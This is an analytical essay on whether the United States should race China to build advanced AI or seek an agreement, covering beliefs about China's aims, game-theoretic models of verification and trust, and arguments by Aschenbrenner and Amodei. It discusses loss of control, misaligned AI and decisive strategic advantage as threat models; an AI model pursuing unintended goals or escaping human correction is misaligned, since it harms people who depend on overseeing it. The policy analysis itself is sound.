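# Beliefs about China's intentions and the choice between an AI race and an AI agreement

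## Why a rival's intentions matter to AI strategy

Companies in the United States and China are far ahead of the rest of the world in building the most capable artificial intelligence (AI). Researchers, executives and officials who expect AI to soon become far more powerful disagree about how the United States should deal with China. Some want the United States to build these more powerful systems first, with as large a lead as possible. Others want the two governments to agree on limits to how far and how fast anyone advances AI. Each argument depends partly on technical judgements about AI, and usually also on assumptions about what China's leaders want and fear, and whether they would sign an agreement and keep it.

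Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, a leading American AI company. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he called misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend, "a real risk with a measurable probability of happening". He still thought it untenable to stop the technology or even slow it substantially. If every company in the democracies stopped, he wrote, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going", and he saw no way to persuade them to stop. So he asked the US government to withhold chips and chip-making equipment from China, which would give democracies a buffer of a few years to build more carefully. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares share his fear of misalignment but want a treaty. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, part of the online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that any government that understood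 the danger would "desperately wish to sign onto a treaty" and would help enforce it.

Amodei also disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about how likely AI is to cause disaster. He rejects the claim that disaster can be shown from first principles to be inevitable, or even probable. They think that building superhuman AI is suicide for whoever does it, and their forecast about foreign governments depends on those governments coming to agree. By September 2026 Amodei had shifted to arguing that the industry must slow itself down, though he still wanted to deny China chips, as Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

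Two 2026 pieces from Washington think tanks both favour talks with Beijing about AI safety, and differ mostly in their reading of Chinese officials. Chris McGuire, who led US–China AI policy at the National Security Council under President Biden, wrote *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* before the May summit between Presidents Trump and Xi. He predicted that Beijing would use a dialogue to seek access to American technology. He thought it extremely unlikely to accept meaningful limits and unlikely to abide by any it did accept, and he wanted to extend the American lead from eight months to eighteen or twenty-four. Ahead of the talks planned for September, analysts at the Center for American Progress saw "signs that there might be an opening". They expected no treaty, but they wanted officials to start discussing how to moderate the speed of AI development, and thought it more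 foolish to leave the opening untested than to test it.

### The terms of the argument

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Many of the companies that build them are aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, describe as AI that can automate most of the tasks humans perform. Superintelligence goes well beyond that: it is AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. (Since September 2026 the US administration has also used "super intelligence" as its name for AI in general, so a presidential remark about it need not refer to anything superhuman.)

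One fear about AI is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. The competing fear is that somebody keeps control and uses it against everyone else. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. In an essay on the race, Mateusz of the research group Convergence Analysis quotes Bostrom's own definition, which includes the phrase "complete world domination". In the usual account of how AI could confer such a lead, AI systems come to do most of the work of improving AI, and a small lead then grows until the leader can design weapons, run cyberattacks and expand its industry at a level nobody else can match. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei suggested that a country three years behind in AI might be like medieval swordsmen facing marines of the Second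 World War.

People who expect the winner of an AI race to keep control of its AI will see a Chinese victory as the catastrophe. Amadori and colleagues call this the dominance doctrine. People who hold what they call the extinction doctrine expect nobody to keep control, so they will see an American victory as a catastrophe too, and will care about China because it would also have to stop developing AI. People who hold the replacement doctrine think AI will take over a great deal of human work without upsetting the balance of power, so they have much less reason to worry about China's intentions.

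Frontier models need huge amounts of compute, meaning the chips and computing time used to train and run them. Export controls are legal limits on selling technology abroad, and in this debate they mainly cover advanced AI chips and the tools that make them. The Biden administration imposed sweeping export controls of this kind on China in October 2022. A restraint agreement is a deal in which states limit AI development or deployment, a bigger commitment than exchanging information. Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping such an agreement.

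Governments also learn about each other through Track II dialogues, talks between experts who do not represent their governments. In Track 1.5 talks, officials join in a private capacity. *Ahead of Beijing*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes a trip that resembled these dialogues. In April 2026, a group from the institute spent six days in Shanghai and Beijing, with loss of control over AI as the shared focus.

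### Four beliefs about a rival

Claims about what China "wants" usually fold together four beliefs:

- Aim: is the rival racing for superintelligence or dominance?
- Concern: does it fear losing control of AI?
- Consent: would it sign limits?
- Compliance: would it keep them?

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. The easiest combination to find is concern about AI's dangers without agreement to limit its development. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, starts from this problem: nobody gains from machines that go rogue, but AI brings real benefits and states do not want to fall behind. In mid-November 2026, *Qiushi*, the theory journal of the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), carried a warning that AI could develop goals at odds with human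 expectations and threaten human survival. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) notes that the article did not call for a slowdown.

A government that refuses to slow down alone might still slow down together with its rival. *US China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* argues for a treaty on the grounds that each side may hold back from regulating because it fears giving the other an advantage, and that a mutual limit would remove that reason. Whether China would sign a treaty cannot be judged without knowing its terms. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that Beijing will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. Beijing could hold that position and still accept a different deal.

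A government can also sign a treaty and then break it. North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and built nuclear weapons anyway. Yudkowsky and Soares still find some hope in its example, because even a regime that flouted international law to get nuclear weapons has never used them. They attribute this to its leaders knowing that there would be no winners. Some American sceptics expect China to welcome an AI treaty because it plans to cheat. They reason that the law would hold American firms to the terms while the CCP let Chinese firms ignore them.

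A government can also comply without sharing the worry. McGuire, a hawk, thinks China would be far more likely to keep an agreement if it feared detection and reprisal by a country with superior AI. Yudkowsky and Soares, who advocate a treaty, would similarly rely on the threat of force from a coalition of great powers to restrain a leader who does not believe in the danger. Shlomit Wagman argues more generally in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026) that restraint is rational for either side only when it has enough confidence that the other is also constrained. She does not think this confidence requires trust.

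A rival's aim doesn't by itself determine whether it would accept an agreement, though people treat beliefs about aim as decisive more often than any others. A government with no interest in superintelligence might refuse limits because they would hamper ordinary industry, or because it dislikes foreign inspectors. A government that was racing hard might be keen to sign if it thought it was losing. McGuire's strategy depends on this second possibility, since he believes China is trying to catch up and would negotiate seriously only once the gap looked hopeless.

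### Why capability does not reveal intention

Outsiders can estimate a state's capabilities fairly well, but it is harder to tell what the state would choose to do with them. In spring 2026, McGuire estimated that China was eight months behind the United States in AI and would produce only about 2 percent as much AI computing power as American firms that year. Neither estimate measures what China's leaders want. The hardware also reveals little about their intentions, because chips that serve shopping assistants can also train a frontier model.

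McGuire thinks China's government is bent on closing the gap in chips, while others think China is responding to the shortage by pursuing a different goal. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, argues in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* that spreading AI through existing industries suits China's strengths, which include a strong industrial base and plenty of specialised data. The article adds that the government has made no concerted move to centralise compute, which a serious state-led push for AGI would need. This is decent evidence about China's aims, but if the strategy is a response to scarce chips, it could change if chips became plentiful.

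Secrecy makes China's intentions harder to assess than its data centres are. *No to an AI armistice with China*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, says that the CCP began shutting down important American intelligence sources in China about fifteen years ago, and concludes that Washington would probably miss violations of a deal. The piece opposes any agreement, but the loss of sources weakens pessimistic estimates of Chinese intentions as much as optimistic ones.

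It is also unclear who speaks for China, and a writer can find quotations to show that it is dismissive, alarmed or racing. On 14 September 2026 a Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called the current American discussion of AI "fear-mongering", according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026). The warning in *Qiushi* came two months later, but it might express the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. The Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", as jacquesthibs reports.

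Governments have reasons to mislead, too. A government would praise cooperation before an agreement whether it meant to keep the agreement or break it, so the praise is cheap talk and doesn't show which it intends. A costly signal is an act that a state with hostile aims would be unlikely to take because it would lose too much by doing so. Opening data centres to foreign inspectors might be one.

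Chinese observers face the same puzzle about Americans. Amodei's September essay argued for slowing down AI, asked that chips be kept from China, and warned that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world", as quoted in The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026). Someone could have written this essay out of a sincere fear of AI or as part of a plan to hold China down. China's commerce ministry called it further proof that the United States was pursuing technological hegemony. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the Chinese state broadcaster, similarly warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's rise.

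A rival's intentions can also change in response to what a state does. In a security dilemma, steps one state takes for its own safety look threatening to another, which responds in kind. Mateusz found that the CCP had not stated clearly whether it would pursue AI for a decisive strategic advantage, and thought that an American crash programme might well trigger the Chinese programme that the American programme's backers claimed to be responding to. If so, part of what American analysts describe as China's aim is a reaction to American policy.

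### Why China, and who else

In his January essay, Amodei ranks the CCP first among the actors who might use AI to seize power, because China is second only to the United States in AI capability, is the country most likely to overtake it, and combines an autocratic government with a high-tech surveillance state. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes American and Chinese companies as by far the leaders in frontier models. According to Transformer, American fears of losing an AI race date from 2017, when China's State Council set the goal of making China a world leader in AI by 2030.

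Russia comes up much less than China. Amodei observes that most other undemocratic countries have no companies that produce frontier models. Russia matters more as a power whose agreement a treaty would need, and Yudkowsky and Soares include it in the coalition they imagine deterring a defector.

Rival AI companies are a closer parallel, since each can ask the same four questions about its competitors. Thorbecke thinks Silicon Valley executives cite China as their reason for racing, while the strongest pressure comes from one another. Here too, statements are a poor guide to conduct. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports one group's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before, while its chief executive was calling for a slowdown.

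### What each kind of evidence can show

Some kinds of evidence bear directly on one belief and hardly at all on another.

| Evidence | Aim | Concern | Consent | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official statements | Declared goals | Whether leaders name the risk, and how senior they are | Terms they say they would accept | Almost nothing |
| Spending, chips and domestic rules | Whether the state concentrates compute on AGI | Whether it imposes safety rules that cost its firms something | Little | Whether it can make its own firms obey |
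| Practice of Chinese labs | What the labs try to build | Effort spent on safety | Little | Whether firms keep voluntary promises |
| Unofficial expert dialogues | Experts' impressions | Experts' worries, which leaders may not share | Terms that might be acceptable | Little |
| Government talks | Little | Whom each side sends and what they raise | What each side has agreed to or refused | Little until a deal exists |
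| Earlier agreements | How often states misjudged a rival | Little | What China has signed before | Its record in other fields |
| Verification research | Nothing | Nothing | Which checks a state might tolerate | The chance of catching a cheat |
| Surveys and experiments | What people believe about the rival | Worry among the public and experts | Support for limits | How players behave under simulated agreements |

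Even direct evidence can fit more than one belief about China's intentions. According to McGuire, the United States sent leading technical experts to the official AI dialogue in 2024, while China sent diplomats who complained about export controls. He infers that Beijing sees safety talks as a way to close the gap. The episode would also fit a government that worries about AI but worries more about the chip ban.

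Whether China would comply with an AI agreement is the question with the least direct evidence. In 2024 the United States and China agreed that a human would make any decision to use nuclear weapons, but they have not agreed to any limit on AI development that either could have kept or broken. Estimates of whether China would honour such a limit therefore rely on its conduct in other fields and on how easily inspectors could detect violations.

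## Game theory: when beliefs about a rival change the best choice

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. An analyst who puts numbers on how much a government values each outcome can calculate how confident that government must be in its rival before restraint becomes its better policy. The analyst can also identify cases in which the government should do the same thing whatever it believes about the rival.

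### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

Most formal writing on an AI race uses one of two games. In both, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate (hold back on AI) or defect (race ahead), so neither can wait to see what the other does.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) credits the prisoner's dilemma to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians who devised it at the research institute RAND in 1950. In the usual story, police question two suspects separately. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but if both betray, both end up worse off than if both had stayed silent.

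In the assurance game, or stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag if they work together, or a rabbit each if they work alone. A hunter who waits for the stag while the other chases rabbits catches nothing. Each therefore prefers to hunt the stag if he expects the other to do the same, and otherwise prefers to chase rabbits.

The games differ in what a player wants to do when the other cooperates. In the prisoner's dilemma, he wants to take advantage by defecting, so a promise to cooperate can't be relied on unless somebody can enforce it. In the assurance game, he wants to cooperate too, and needs only enough confidence that the other will. A pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium if neither player could gain by changing only his own choice. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma. In the assurance game, mutual cooperation is also an equilibrium, but players who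 distrust each other can get stuck in mutual defection, which is worse for both.

### How much confidence restraint requires

Suppose a government values the four possible outcomes as follows. The numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Government restrains | 4 | 0 |
| Government races | 3 | 1 |

This is an assurance game, because restraint is the better reply to restraint (4 against 3) and racing is the better reply to racing (1 against 0). Let p be the probability that the rival restrains. The expected payoff is 4p for restraint and 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p, for racing, so restraint is the better choice when p is above 1/2. A government that puts p at 60 percent should restrain (2.4 against 2.2), and one that puts it at 40 percent should race (1.8 against 1.6). Two advisers could agree on everything about AI itself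 and still recommend opposite policies because they disagree about how likely the rival is to restrain.

The threshold rises as holding back alone becomes more dangerous. If holding back alone were worth −4 instead of 0, the game would still be an assurance game, but the government would need to be at least 5/6 sure that its rival would also hold back.

Verification lowers the threshold for choosing restraint. Suppose the government would catch a cheating rival with probability d, in time to start racing itself and collect 1 instead of 0. Restraint is then worth 4p + d(1 − p), and is the better choice when p is at least (1 − d)/(2 − d). With a detection rate of 80 percent, the threshold falls from 1/2 to 1/6. If the rival can also catch the government, with the same probability, racing alone seldom succeeds, and the threshold drops to (1 − d)/(2 + d), or 1/14 at the same detection rate.

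The words "in time" matter a great deal. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, quotes Hunter Ash, a critic of AI safety advocates, who thinks the comparison with nuclear arms control fails on this point. A country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, so its enemies have time to respond. Ash argues that on the safety advocates' own view of AGI, building it and firing it are the same act. If he is right, discovering a secret project on the day it succeeds is too late, and d should count only cheating discovered well before then.

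Under a treaty, p is mostly the probability that the rival complies. A refusal to sign would be public, and the government could keep racing with little lost except time. The danger is therefore a rival that signs and then cheats. The rival's aim and its concern about AI affect p indirectly, because they determine how the rival values the four outcomes.

### Where the belief decides nothing

People who expect the winner of an AI race to dominate the world may value racing alone more than mutual restraint. If racing alone is worth 5 and the other payoffs stay the same, the expected value of racing is 1 + 4p, which is higher than the 4p from restraint at every value of p. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, and the government does better by racing whether or not it trusts the rival.

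Catching the rival more often does not change this, but it helps if the rival can catch the government. With detection at 80 percent on both sides, an attempt to race alone yields 5 only one time in five and otherwise ends in a mutual race. Its average payoff is 1.8, far less than the 4 from mutual restraint. Restraint is then the better choice if the government sees at least a 1/12 chance that its rival will also restrain itself. A government that expects a huge prize from racing alone can therefore have good reason to restrain itself, provided it knows that it could not cheat unseen.

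At the other extreme, suppose that if anyone races, the result is a catastrophe worth 0 to everybody. Restraint is then worth 4p and racing is worth 0, so racing is never better, and it equals restraint only when the rival is certain to race. Mateusz quotes an argument that this is a "suicide race", in which both sides lose massively if either crosses the finish line. People who hold the extinction doctrine are close to this position, so a low opinion of China gives them no reason to race.

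Most governments would presumably put the chance of catastrophe somewhere between zero and certainty. If any race has a probability q of ending in catastrophe, then in the case where racing alone is worth 5, the lone racer's expected payoff is 5(1 − q), which falls below 4 once q passes 20 percent. Above that level, the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game, and the best choice starts to depend on p. At a 30 percent risk, the government needs to be about 58 percent sure that its rival will cooperate, and at a 50 percent risk, only 25 percent sure.

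*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* generalizes this result. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the game changes at a 10 percent risk of catastrophe. This threshold does not depend on how bad it would be to lose to the rival, and the post uses that to argue against people who cite the horror of losing as proof that an agreement cannot work. That is a fair point about which game is being played. But within the assurance game, a worse loss still raises the confidence a government needs, as the change from 0 to −4 showed, so much of the hawks' worry still holds.

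### When one side's choice changes the other's

The examples so far treat p as a fixed fact about the rival. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the political scientist Robert Jervis described two models in which a rival's behaviour depends on how others treat it. In the deterrence model, the rival is an aggressor looking for weakness, so concessions encourage it and firmness restrains it. In the spiral model, both states mainly want to be safe but face a security dilemma, so threats only make them more afraid. Historians usually illustrate the deterrence model with Germany in the 1930s and the spiral model with Europe before 1914.

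In the original table, a government that puts p at 40 percent should race, by a narrow margin, if p is fixed. But if the spiral model holds, and the rival is 60 percent likely to restrain if the government does and 20 percent likely if the government races, restraint has the higher expected payoff, 2.4 to 1.4. If the two percentages are reversed, as the deterrence model would suggest, racing has the higher expected payoff, 2.2 to 0.8. The choice of model matters far more in this example than a modest error in the original estimate.

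All of these assumptions appear in the AI debate. McGuire's argument that China will bargain seriously only when it cannot hope to catch up fits the deterrence model. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, are closer to the spiral model. They see little sign that China is racing for superintelligence today, but think it may feel compelled to if the idea of a race takes hold. According to Mateusz, advocates of racing more commonly claim that China would race whatever the United States did, which makes p low and fixed. These claims are hard to test by racing, because China would respond to an American crash programme with its own whether it was ambitious or frightened.

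Andrew Kydd built the uncertainty about motives into the game in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). A trustworthy state has the preferences of the assurance game and would return cooperation, while an untrustworthy state has those of the prisoner's dilemma and would exploit cooperation. Neither side knows which type it faces. Trust is the probability a state assigns to the other being trustworthy, and the state cooperates only if that probability is high enough. Two trustworthy states can therefore end up in conflict because each wrongly fears the other. But Kydd argued that states which learn sensibly from each other's behaviour will reach correct beliefs more often than false ones, so a long conflict is some evidence that at least one side is untrustworthy.

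A trustworthy state can escape mutual suspicion by sending a costly signal, meaning a gesture that lowers its own payoff, but only if the gesture would hurt an untrustworthy state more. Suppose a government and its rival will both race unless the rival makes a gesture that persuades the government to hold back. A trustworthy rival would then hold back too, and would gain 3 by moving from a mutual race (1) to mutual restraint (4). An untrustworthy rival that values racing alone at 5 would gain 4. It would therefore accept a larger loss to make the gesture, so a gesture that hurts both types equally can't show which type the rival is. Letting foreign inspectors into data centres could, because it would ruin a secret project but might only embarrass a state with nothing to hide.

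### Formal models of an AI race

The best-known early model is *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each chooses how much effort to put into safety. Skimping on safety makes a team more likely to win, and the winner's level of safety determines the chance of disaster. In the model, more teams and more enmity between them can raise the danger. Knowledge of one another's capabilities raises it too, because teams that know they are close skimp more on safety. Verification provides different information, about whether a rival is keeping its word.

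No player in that model can regard disaster as worse than losing to a bitter enemy. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) drops this restriction, which makes a large difference.

Two other papers varied what the racers know in their models. Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager (2024) studied how uncertainty about each side's capabilities affects spending on safety. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) as modelling a race to deploy a risky technology, in which a state that waits can learn more about it. The state must then weigh the benefit of waiting against the chance that a rival will not wait.

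*The Manhattan Trap*, by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues against racing from the premises used to justify it. As Mateusz summarises it, they accept that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and know this. They argue that these premises also imply a high risk of war between great powers, loss of control, and a dangerous concentration of power inside the winning country. They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, another name for the assurance game. The conclusion holds only if leaders fear these dangers more than they fear defeat. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was falling behind.

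In Abraham and colleagues' model, two identical countries each choose a normal or an accelerated programme. Exactly one of them will build AGI, and it receives A while the other receives B. If only one country accelerates, the slower one still builds AGI first with probability x, which is less than 1/2. If either country accelerates, both lose c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, and a stag hunt, which is a kind of coordination game, if it is smaller. For example, if A is 10, B is 2 and x is 1/4, the threshold is c = 2.

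Abraham and colleagues assume that a single accelerating country creates all of the shared risk. Once a rival has accelerated, accelerating too adds no danger, so in this model a country always wants to match a rival that races. They acknowledge that the game would change if two reckless programmes were more dangerous than one.

They also let the game run for many rounds, with AGI possibly arriving in any of them. Cooperation can then be sustained by the threat that if either country accelerates once, both will accelerate permanently. This threat works best when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and both countries gain more in the meantime from steady progress than from racing. It is much weaker if AGI is about to arrive, because little time remains to punish a country that accelerates. Believing that AGI will arrive soon therefore makes cooperation harder to sustain, even if beliefs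 about China stay the same.

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also published by RAND, is more pessimistic about repeated play. He starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China in which the stable outcome is mutual sabotage. In his model, repeated play, the prospect of AI-designed "wonder weapons" and the option of a pre-emptive strike each made the rivalry less stable. Conditions for cooperation could emerge only when he added shared risks that build up over time, such as misuse and misalignment.

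Of these models, the one by Roussel and colleagues shows most clearly where trust matters. Two states each choose to race, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if the racer wins, or to pause and take full precautions. The cost of catastrophe is a multiple of the benefit of winning safely. Below one threshold, both states race even if each expects the other to pause. Above a higher threshold, each pauses even if it expects the other to race. Expectations about the rival decide the outcome only between the two. For two evenly matched states, the formulas in the paper's appendix give these thresholds:

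| Conditions | A mutual pause becomes stable | Pausing is best whatever the rival does |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low technical uncertainty | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, higher technical uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Winner gains less, low technical uncertainty | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the first row, a leader who thinks catastrophe is as bad as victory is good will race whatever the rival does, and one who thinks it is ten times as bad will pause whatever the rival does. For a leader who thinks it is five times as bad, the best choice depends on what the rival will do.

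A large lead can make the trailing state less willing to pause than the leading one. Under the conditions of the first row, if one state's lead is large enough that it wins 88 percent of the time when both make the same choice, it will pause whatever its rival does once catastrophe is 1.4 times as bad as winning is good. The trailing state won't join a pause until that ratio reaches 3.6, because racing is its best chance of catching up. Roussel and colleagues call the range in between "Subversion". This is a problem for McGuire's plan to widen the American lead until China negotiates, although the model leaves out the bargaining and the threat of reprisal he relies on. The model's "pause" is also milder than a ban, because when both states pause, one of them still goes on to build superintelligence safely and win.

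*Racing to Ruin* (Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, 2026) models two firms that push a dangerous technology forward until they choose to stop for good. Each suspects that the other may be a "crazy type" that never stops. In the version of the model where trust varies, two rational firms would prefer to stop immediately if they could count on each other. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When it is moderate, the firms may either stop immediately or race to disaster. When it is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. At moderate trust, faster detection can initially make things worse, because each firm is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself. Stopping immediately becomes stable again only when detection is fast enough.

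In Fudenberg and Koh's second paper, firms can slow down and speed up again while safety research advances at a steady pace. When the risk is low, the firms race. When it is high, permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium. At intermediate levels, racing and keeping pace with safety research are both equilibria, and a firm cannot reach the safer one just by slowing down, because the result depends on how its rival responds. In one example, a leader that slows down and finds that its rival keeps racing loses less than 2 percent of the value of racing from the start. If the loss were really that small, a government could slow down to test its rival's intentions without giving up much. The loss would be much larger if a short delay could make a country lose the race. Fudenberg and Koh also found that at intermediate risk, cooperation breaks down if firms can hide new capabilities for too long.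 They built both models around companies and suggest only tentatively that the results may apply to the United States and China.

### What the models take as given

All of these models depend on probabilities and payoffs that someone has to supply. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries have the same information and judge the risks and benefits alike. Roussel and colleagues treat the cost of catastrophe as an objective fact and leave differing beliefs about it to later work. Trust is central to *Racing to Ruin*, but even there the modellers choose the starting level of trust.

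The payoffs are as uncertain as the rival's intentions. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that the winner would gain a decisive advantage and conclude that racing is in nobody's interest. Mateusz points to American failures in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq as evidence that even a much stronger country may be unable to impose its will. In the worked example, these arguments would lower the value of racing alone from 5 back towards 3 or below, and p would start to matter again.

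Each government's choice also depends on how it perceives the payoffs. Roussel and colleagues argue that leaders are coming to see loss of control as more costly, which would bring a stable pause closer. Most of their evidence comes from Western scientists, American opinion polls, and policy in the United States and Britain. It provides little information about how China's leaders weigh the same danger, and a mutual pause requires both governments to see loss of control as costly enough.

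A state is also not a single player. Roussel and colleagues note that American presidents also have elections to win, which can favour policies that are bad for the country in the long run. China's leadership, ministries and companies may want different things too. A low p could mean that Beijing would deliberately break its promise, or that it would try to keep it but fail to control its own companies. Stricter inspection of those companies might solve the second problem with Beijing's help, but Beijing would resist inspection if it planned to break its promise.

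## How arguments for an AI race describe the Chinese Communist Party

People who want the United States to win an AI race make two kinds of claim about the Chinese Communist Party. The first is about its values. They say that a Party with superintelligence would make its rule permanent at home and might dominate everyone else. The second is about its behaviour. They say that China will race whatever the United States does, or will steal what it cannot build. In the game tables, accepting a claim about values lowers the payoff from holding back alone, while accepting a claim about behaviour lowers p, the probability that the rival restrains itself. Writers often move between the two kinds of claim without distinguishing them, though whether a government is brutal or decent does not settle whether it will race. The main texts offer plenty of evidence that a Chinese victory would be dangerous,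 but much less that China is bound to race.

### Aschenbrenner: win first, then offer a deal

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the fullest version of the argument in *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay that Transformer describes as widely read. His chapter on China begins with military power. In the 1991 Gulf War, an American-led coalition about 20 to 30 years ahead in military technology beat the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, because AI scientists would do decades of weapons research in a few years. He expects such a lead would even let a country find and destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons before the enemy could use them.

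He then argues that China could compete. In 2024 he rated its best models as equal to those of second-tier American labs, and he expected it to close the gap by outbuilding the United States and stealing its algorithms. Over the previous decade, China had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. It could already make chips in the same class as Nvidia's A100. He thought security at American labs was so poor that China could copy their key ideas or even a finished model. His expectations for Chinese chip production look too high so far. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy article, cites an analysis that expected Huawei to produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027.

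As for China's intentions, Aschenbrenner predicts that the Party will make an extraordinary effort if and when it "wakes up" to AGI. He compares China to Google, which seemed far behind when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 but was a serious competitor a year and a half later. He admits that the Party might prove incompetent, or might decide that AI threatens its rule and stifle it with regulation. He would not count on either, so he wants the United States to plan for a full Chinese effort.

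Aschenbrenner's claims about values are much firmer. He argues that past dictators needed soldiers and police who might refuse orders, and that a dictator with obedient robots would not need them. He says he does not know what the Party intends, and offers its record instead: the mass deaths under Mao, the detention of a million Uyghurs, the crushing of Hong Kong, pervasive surveillance, threats to take Taiwan by force, and the wish for a world order centred on China. Most of this record concerns people already under Beijing's control. It is good evidence of what a Chinese victory might mean, but weak evidence that the Party is pursuing one through AI.

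Aschenbrenner considers a safety treaty fanciful, but his reason has little to do with the Party's character. Two governments that took AGI seriously enough to fear it would also see that whichever fell a few months behind might never catch up, so each would be tempted to cheat. Nuclear arms control in the 1980s was different, he argues, because both sides kept thousands of warheads and neither could overwhelm the other with a secret crash programme. An AGI treaty would be a prisoner's dilemma in which cheating is detected too late, and the same problem would arise between two democracies. Answering his argument would therefore require fast and reliable detection rather than a more favourable view of Beijing.

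He does allow for a deal once the United States is clearly going to win. A lead of about two years would let American developers spend perhaps six months of it on safety at a critical point, while a lead of two months would leave them no time to spare. The United States would then promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept safety norms and limits on the spread of the technology. His model is nuclear non-proliferation, in which the United States offered help with civilian nuclear power and backed the rules with its military strength. He expects China to agree because it would have no better option.

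Aschenbrenner thinks that China would agree to a deal once beaten, and that American power would ensure it complied. He implicitly assumes that Beijing would trust an American promise of non-interference, even though by his own account the United States would by then be able to disarm China. Beijing would also have to hold back while the American lead grew. Aschenbrenner expects tremendous incentives to strike first, and hopes that the offer of a deal would prevent a last-ditch attack. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics which warned that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American AI effort if it believed American companies were nearing AGI. He argues that China could see a lead that Americans regard as a safety margin as a sign that its time to act was running out.

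### Amodei: from the "entente" to coordination

Dario Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* proposed an "entente", an idea he credited to a draft from RAND. As Transformer summarises it, a group of allied countries would develop AI quickly while keeping key chips from their rivals. Authoritarian countries could then convert to liberal democracy and share in the economic benefits, or face a superior military equipped with AI. Beijing would have to concede much more than under Aschenbrenner's deal, which would leave the Party in power. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark notes that others privately call the same strategy "hegemony" or "crush China", and argues that it would harm American security regardless of its ethics.

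By January 2026, Amodei had described his fears in more detail. Like Aschenbrenner, he expects AI surveillance and autonomous weapons to free autocrats from depending on people who might refuse orders. He argues that the Party would use AI this way because it has already done so against the Uyghurs. He ranks the Party above democracies that are competitive in AI in his list of threats. He includes those democracies because they too could turn these tools on their own people, and he ranks AI companies fourth. He says that he has no animosity toward China and that the Chinese people are the most likely victims.

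The magazine Current Affairs calls this a "shockingly simplistic view" in which good democracies must stop bad autocracies. The ranking shows that Amodei's view is less crude. The magazine's better objection is that authoritarian rule is an internal matter and doesn't by itself make a country a threat to others. Most of Amodei's evidence about the Party does concern its conduct inside China. His case for the danger abroad is based on capability. He argues that if only one country's military controlled such AI and no other country had an equivalent, the rest could not defend themselves.

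Amodei's statement that authoritarian countries "would simply keep going" is a claim about their behaviour. He supports it by saying that AI has enormous economic and military value and that nobody has a meaningful way to enforce a halt. Neither reason is specific to the Party, and a Chinese official could use both to argue that the United States would never stop. Amodei similarly predicts that if one company does not build powerful AI, others will do so nearly as fast.

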